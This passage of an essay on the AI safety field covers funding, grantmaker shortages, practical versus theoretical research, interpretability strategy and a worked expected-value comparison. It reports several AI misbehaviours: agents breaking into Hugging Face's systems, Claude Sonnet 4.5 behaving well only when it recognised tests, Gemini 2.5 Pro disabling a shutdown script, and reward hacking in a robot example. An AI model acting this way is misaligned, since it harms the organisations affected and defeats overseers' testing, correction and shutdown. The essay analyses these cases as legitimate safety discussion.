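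Funding also raises questions about independence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. TNW argued that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A researcher who already suspects the industry of inventing or exploiting the danger would have a new reason to keep away from the field, and the suspicion would be harder to dismiss.

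### Why funders say they need founders

Coefficient Giving's grantmakers regularly tell 80,000 Hours that a lack of staff limits how much they can give, and other large funders report the same. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job. If they give out $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. If the job stays unfilled, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

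Funders are partly responsible for the shortage. They want people who know AI safety well and can also judge character, and they are reluctant to trust anyone else with millions of dollars, so even junior posts are hard to get. Their caution affects grant applicants too. The 80,000 Hours writer has often heard that somebody would not "come across well on Capitol Hill". This is a sensible worry about a future lobbyist, but it means that the field sometimes judges people on their manners, even though it complains of being judged that way itself.

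Grantmakers also say that good projects are scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. The program's website, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Before the recent surge of money, Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had been surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to start, though he also blamed a shortage of technical grantmakers.

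Founders can be scarce even when many people are willing to do the work. A single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects. Some of the rejected projects are bad, but others may be good ones that an overworked grantmaker misjudged. Many capable people also have better-paid alternatives. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving described two researchers whose obstacle was practical. They were leaving a major AI company and considering other jobs, and they started a new organisation because a grant came through in time. She thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

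Sometimes a funder has to suggest a project as well as pay for it. When Hazell worked at Coefficient Giving, he suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had considered this before but went ahead only after receiving his advice and a grant. Its staff were already committed to the cause, so ordinary doubt about whether the plan was worth the effort had probably held them back.

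These examples suggest that persuading more people to donate is no longer the most urgent problem in AI safety, at least for projects that large funders like. People whose work those funders dislike, such as critics in the position of Cremer and Kemp, may still depend on small donors, and so may groups that refuse money from anyone with a stake in AI.

### What application figures could show

The number of people applying for jobs and fellowships ought to be a better guide to reluctance than how much a few billionaires spend. If Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and his colleagues' public agreement made it easier to admit worrying about extinction, applications should have risen afterwards.

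But a rise in applications would not by itself show that stigma had fallen. Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million the month before, so there would soon have been more jobs to apply for, some of them better paid. Millions of people also learned from the resignation that the field existed. Some may have applied because the warning frightened them, and would have been just as willing to apply a year earlier if they had heard it then. Totals can also rise because the same people send more applications, which AI tools have made much easier.

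Organisations could separate some of these explanations by counting applicants rather than applications, and by comparing jobs with the same pay and requirements before and after September. They could also ask applicants when they first took the danger seriously. Falling stigma should mostly bring in people who had worried for years but kept quiet, especially from places where the association is damaging, such as Republican congressional offices. If most of the new applicants had never thought about the subject before the summer, publicity would be the better explanation.

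## Arguments for and against starting from practical problems

People who decide to work on or fund existential risk reduction must then choose a project. Some advisers tell them to start with practical, well-defined problems, while others warn that such problems are rarely the important ones. The advice can also affect whether people join the field, because someone who cannot picture the work may never apply.

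"Be practical" can mean several things. An advocate may want to describe the cause through concrete tasks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A researcher may want to choose tasks that give quick feedback, so that mistakes show up within weeks. A donor may prefer causes with proven results, which usually means funding something like malaria nets instead of existential risk reduction. Evidence for one of these proposals may not support the others. For example, the asteroid search was a well-defined task, and astronomers could count what they had found, but they could not identify anyone whose life it had saved.

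### Whether anyone can judge an unproven cause

In February 2011, the graduate student who had criticised Yudkowsky's public relations explained on LessWrong why he kept changing his mind about focusing on existential risk. He accepted that preventing extinction would be enormously valuable. But many educated people think it is almost impossible to predict the future more than a few decades ahead, and he thought advocates might not be giving this enough weight.

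Like Pinker later, he was suspicious of long chains of estimates, because a slightly generous guess at each step can greatly inflate the result. He therefore wanted any charity he supported to be well thought out to some minimum standard. Otherwise, an organisation doing bad work could outrank every ordinary charity just by mentioning extinction. He also worried that an unpopular cause might demand more sacrifice than its supporters could sustain. Even so, he leaned in favour of the work.

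Commenters replied that multiplying probabilities is the correct way to estimate the likelihood of a chain of events, so any fault would lie in particular guesses, not in the method. One pointed out that economists who study climate change also have to guess about technology, population and war 90 years ahead. Another took the student's doubts much further and advised people to work only where they can see from real-world results whether they are helping.

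Peter Wildeford argued against unproven causes in 2013. He agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but he doubted that they can do so reliably. He pointed to errors in global health, where researchers can check their estimates. GiveWell once thought that the charity VillageReach saved a life for less than $1,000, but later was not sure that it had any effect. A published estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets behind it, and the corrected figure was $326.43.

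Advocates of existential risk work sometimes argue that the stakes are so high that it would still be the better choice if their estimates were wrong by a factor of 1,000. Wildeford pointed out that mortgage securities defaulted about 200 times as often as rating agencies had claimed before the 2008 financial crisis, even though the agencies had real data and a financial market to learn from. Estimates about extinction could be even worse, because nobody can check them against results.

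These examples are a good reason to distrust impressive figures, especially since donors tend to notice the charities whose estimates are too high. But they don't show how large the discount should be. Suppose a donor hears that a project to reduce extinction risk is 10,000 times as good as malaria nets. Dividing by 96, the error in the deworming figure, still leaves it about 100 times as good. To prefer the nets, the donor would have to believe that estimates about extinction are typically too high by much more than a factor of 96. That is plausible, but the health examples can't establish it.

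Wildeford compared unproven causes to a lottery with unknown odds. A ticket costs $2, the prize is $100, and the chance of winning is somewhere between about 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. He found the bet unattractive, but if every chance in that range is equally likely, the average chance is about 5.3% and the ticket's expected value is $5.33. Refusing could still be sensible if the seller knows more about the odds than the buyer, as a charity usually knows more about its work than a donor does.

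A critic asked whether a movement that followed Wildeford's advice would have told Edward Jenner to drop vaccination, which was also once unproven. But we remember Jenner because he succeeded, and Wildeford had already warned that we don't hear about failed attempts to change the future. Jenner could also test his idea on patients within months, while people trying to prevent extinction have no comparable test for their unproven ideas.

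Wildeford made an exception for projects that would teach donors something, so his objection did not rule out paying to find out what works. He later ran the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which suggests that the objection did not permanently keep even him from working on existential risk. Someone who gives to malaria nets because they accept his argument has a reason for not funding existential risk reduction. Telling them more about how terrible extinction would be would not answer that argument, since Wildeford never doubted it.

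### Careers that depend on a danger

The writer Alexey Guzey objects to careers in existential risk even where the work might be useful. In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, he argues that attention strengthens whatever it is directed at, including things people oppose, though he admits that this belief is "almost metaphysical". His argument about incentives is easier to assess. He says that people will try to finish solving a problem if it is a project, but need the problem to continue if it is their job. He asks what would happen to Yudkowsky's career if AI turned out not to be an existential risk.

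The incentive is real, but firefighters and cancer researchers have it too, and few people would want to do without them. Some people in AI safety have also become less worried despite their jobs. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. These two cases may not be typical, but they show that people can reach conclusions that make their own work seem less necessary.

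Guzey would welcome work on a giant asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years, because the problem would be concrete and people would move on after solving it. But the ten years' warning would probably come from astronomers who had spent their careers searching before anyone knew of such an asteroid. Astronomers have also made their own subject less alarming by ruling out most of the known extinction risk from impacts. His argument therefore supports funding projects with a clear endpoint more than it supports keeping people out of the field.

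He also regrets that talented people who might have cured diseases were drawn away as students by frightening thought experiments. That loss matters a great deal if the danger is imaginary, but if it is real, a few thousand people is a small share of the world's scientists and engineers to have working on it.

His most specific charge is that warnings about AI helped create it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky probably did more than anyone to speed up AGI by getting people, including Altman, interested in it. Someone who accepts this could reasonably avoid dramatic warnings about superintelligence and still work on making AI systems safer.

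### Turning a distant worry into ordinary research

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), a group of researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, tried to start from practical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, in which a system designed for one purpose has harmful effects that its designers did not expect. They thought it unnecessary to bring in superintelligence, and said that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They proposed five problems that researchers could study immediately, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

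| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a new way of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
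| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory as it learned to clean an office, which is dangerous there |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows how a vague fear about side effects can become a research problem. Nobody can list every object that a robot should leave alone, so a designer might penalise it for changing anything. The penalty could grow with *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state and its original state. But then the robot would also try to undo changes that people made, such as moving a chair.

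A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This solves the chair problem but creates another, because doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box might drop it. A student can work on such definitions, and find cases where they fail, without having any opinion about human extinction.

Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to become more important as AI systems took on larger roles. They did not argue that solving the problems would prevent a catastrophe. A narrow definition of the problem can also leave out much of the danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what the original framework had neglected. The framework sorts accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so it has no obvious place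 for, say, a company's decision to release a system it knows is unfinished.

Supporters of this approach hope that people who start with ordinary technical problems will later take on harder ones. It is plausible that ordinary technical problems would attract people, since the machine learning researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed preferred technical material to philosophical arguments. It is much less certain that those people would move on to harder problems. Geoffrey Irving helped to establish the now standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, and went on to lead an organisation that emphasises theory, but other researchers have moved from ambitious problems to more practical ones.

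The surveys and interviews described earlier mostly questioned people once, so they can't show how often either move happens. A more informative study would follow three similar groups of researchers for ten years: those who began with a problem such as reward hacking, those who began with theory, and those who never entered the field. It would also have to record their views at the start, because many of those who seemed to move on to harder problems might have been worried about extinction all along.

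### What quick feedback measures

Neel Nanda, who had wanted simpler introductions to existential risk, leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks a problem it thinks matters for making AGI safe, then looks for a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should show whether the team is making progress.

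The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, which researchers hope will correspond to meaningful concepts. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and improved how accurately the parts could be recombined to reproduce the original activity, but nobody knew what this improvement meant for understanding the model. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built with the tools would handle unfamiliar data better, and for the most part they did not.

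The team got quick feedback throughout this work, but the score had no clear connection to anything the researchers cared about. Their experience is a stronger argument for relevant feedback than for fast feedback.

Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrate the same point with higher stakes. In the company's usual tests, the new model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a pattern in its internal activity linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Even that may be too low, because the correction was only partly effective. A team whose goal was to pass the original tests would have thought it had succeeded.

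Nanda and his colleagues warn about this danger themselves. A lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score in testing yet miss any deception the model doesn't state outright. They advise researchers to keep asking how a task might differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it does.

Advocates of starting from practical problems also recommend trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposed to shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, but it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers found confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they made it clear that shutting down did, the model always complied. Without a practical test, people might still be citing the case as evidence of self-preservation.

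Some of the advice from Nanda's team is harder to defend. The team suggests reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks and dropping it if there are no signs of progress, unless the researcher consciously decides to continue. They concede that this might miss the most important discoveries, but argue that curiosity-driven work already attracts too many researchers, so the next person to join should probably be more practical. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, relies more on curiosity and uses practical tasks mainly as a final check. The success of that work is therefore weak evidence for choosing a task first.

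In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. He thought much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and stopped trying to solve the whole problem, though he added that he was mainly criticising other work. One reply was that most progress comes from small improvements. Another was that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

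*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a more specific objection. Methods that try to explain a model require more resources than methods that only change its behaviour. If researchers judge both by the same practical scores, they will tend to choose the methods that only change behaviour, and the field will keep whatever scores well even if nobody understands the model any better. This could happen even if each choice of the better-scoring method was sensible.

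Quick results may also attract people for reasons unrelated to how useful those results are. Concrete work made some respondents to Greenberg's survey less anxious, but their relief is not evidence that the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Whether most plans avoid the hardest part

Nate Soares thought the field had the wrong targets long before Nanda's team changed direction. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he described a "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training. He expected that its good behaviour would not extend with them. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having children, but they invented birth control once they became clever enough.

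Soares then considered how various research plans would deal with this. One proposal was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. He replied that this assumes a way to keep a very capable system aimed at the truth, which is the problem that needs solving. Another proposal was to divide the work among many narrow AI services. He thought the services would either be too weak to matter or include one general enough to be dangerous.

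A third group was teaching image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous pictures. Soares considered this worth doing, but not much use for controlling a system after the sharp left turn. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe lift. Soares himself drew a comparison with a field of pandemic preparedness that spends most of its effort on getting people to eat more healthily. He feared "death by problem not assailed", in which humanity might fail because hardly anyone had tried to solve the central problem.

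Soares expected his preferred research to take a century at the previous decade's rate of progress, though he thought fifty researchers might do much better than the three to six then working on it. He supported interpretability research but thought its goals were too modest, and three years later Nanda's team adopted even more modest ones.

The criticism depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen. If abilities and good behaviour improve together, making today's models more reliable is real progress. Soares argued mostly against imagined versions of the researchers, and he admitted that he might have misrepresented them. He also said that he did not expect much more warning before the danger arrived. He could be right, but this means that well-behaved models cannot count as evidence against his view, and he gives scientists little idea of what would change his mind before it is too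 late. Transformer reports that recent progress has reassured some researchers but that some of the largest problems remain, which is compatible with Soares's view.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* combines parts of both positions. It cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and argues that far too little effort goes into the central problem, that people cannot reliably supervise systems more capable than they are. But it treats this as a machine learning problem that researchers can study by experiment as models improve. Scalable oversight, one of the five concrete problems from 2016, is an earlier version of this problem. A problem can therefore be both central and practical, unless Soares is right that experiments on weaker systems will reveal little about stronger ones.

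John Wentworth, whose work was among the few plans Soares praised, complained more broadly in *The Field of AI Alignment* that alignment researchers are like the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped the field would mature and make faster progress, but wrote that this hope was "basically dead".

In the discussion that followed, people suggested that researchers flinch from the hard problem and then find reasons to work on something easier. If so, the discomfort that keeps some people out of the field also affects people inside it. But someone who honestly believes that experiments will solve the problem would choose the same projects as someone who is flinching. Yudkowsky's warning against diagnosing a bias instead of answering an argument also applies here, since many researchers would dispute that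 the easier work is useless. An organiser of a conference that Wentworth had praised thought his criticism was too sweeping.

Starting with easier problems can also be a good way for researchers to learn how to approach harder ones. Luke Muehlhauser, now at Coefficient Giving, once advised people to start under the streetlight and then move into the dark. This works only if they do move on to the harder problems, and researchers who publish quickly, get promoted and win grants for work on current models have good reasons not to.

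Theory has had a different problem, which a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* blamed on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute had pioneered one kind of theoretical research and then more or less declared defeat, and many people concluded that any similar approach was hopeless. A leading group's failure is some evidence that a problem is too hard, but this small group had tried only some of the possible approaches.

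### A large bet on theory

In 2026 some researchers got the money to try again on a much larger scale. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new nonprofit will receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Irving leads the organisation, and the other founders include Daniel Murfet, who gave up a permanent university post in mathematics to work on alignment theory.

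Resolution wants reasons to expect that a system which behaves well in testing will also behave well in situations nobody can control. It thinks AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, using methods that give little indication of when those methods will fail. One of its aims is to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour very unlikely, given enough time and data.

For example, the method might have two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. A proof that honest arguments win when both sides play as well as possible would be of little use if practical training never produced systems that played that way. Resolution therefore plans to combine proofs with experiments. It hopes that methods resembling those in its proofs will deserve more confidence, though it does not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe.

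The plan gives theorists some of the quick feedback that Nanda's team wants. AI systems can now do useful mathematics and run experiments, so a researcher can explore many ideas at once and discard those that can't be proved or that fail a test. When the organisation launched, its founders cited AI's recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. But a correct proof can still answer the wrong question. The founders think choosing good questions and definitions still depends on human judgement, and that mistakes in these choices will be hard to catch.

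They acknowledge that all of their research bets could fail, that automation might not work in time, and that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how companies build the most advanced systems. The grant shows that a major funder will support ambitious work without a record of success, but it isn't evidence that the work will succeed. Coefficient Giving was the only funder at the start.

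The money could still attract people who had stayed away. Braun had complained that jobs and grants steer researchers away from ambitious problems, and Resolution promises salaries well above those of universities and other nonprofits. But it wants to hire experienced people and has no plans to train those who need a lot of guidance. Resolution acknowledges that this may worsen the shortage of senior researchers elsewhere and leave fewer opportunities for beginners. A student persuaded by Soares may still have to start with a practical problem because the junior jobs are in practical work.

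### Comparing two projects

People who agree about expected value can still disagree about where to start, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a practical project has a 60% chance of cutting a risk by 2%, and a fundamental project that costs the same has a 3% chance of cutting it by 50%. Each project achieves nothing if it fails.

| Project | Chance of success | Cut in the risk if it succeeds | Expected cut |
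|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Fundamental | 3% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Fundamental, with a lower chance of success | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |

The two projects are equally good if the fundamental one has a 2.4% chance of success, so it is the better choice at 3% and the worse one at 2%. To tell 2% from 3% confidently, a funder would need the results of more than a thousand similar projects, and alignment theory has nothing like that record. A donor who chose the fundamental project because 1.5 is larger than 1.2 would be relying on a difference that nobody can measure. Wildeford's distrust of such estimates is therefore justified in this case.

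The practical project's figures are not much more certain. The 60% may be fairly reliable, because researchers can use feedback to check whether the project meets its own target, such as making a model pass a test. But they can only estimate how much meeting the target would cut the risk of catastrophe, as with the fundamental project. If the true cut is 1% rather than 2%, the practical project's expected reduction is only 0.6%, and the fundamental project is better even at the lower chance of success.

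A large funder can support both projects. If they are independent, and the fundamental one has a 3% chance of success, this cuts the risk by about 2.7% on average. A second practical project might add less than the first did, because the easiest improvements would already have been made, and the same is true of a second theoretical project. The field as a whole therefore has reason to do both kinds of work, even if everyone agrees that one kind is somewhat better.

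An individual usually has to choose between the two projects, and their abilities affect the numbers. A gifted mathematician might raise the fundamental project's chance of success to 4%, making it worth 2%. An engineer with little interest in proofs might lower it to 1%, making it worth 0.5%. The engineer would therefore do more good on the practical project.
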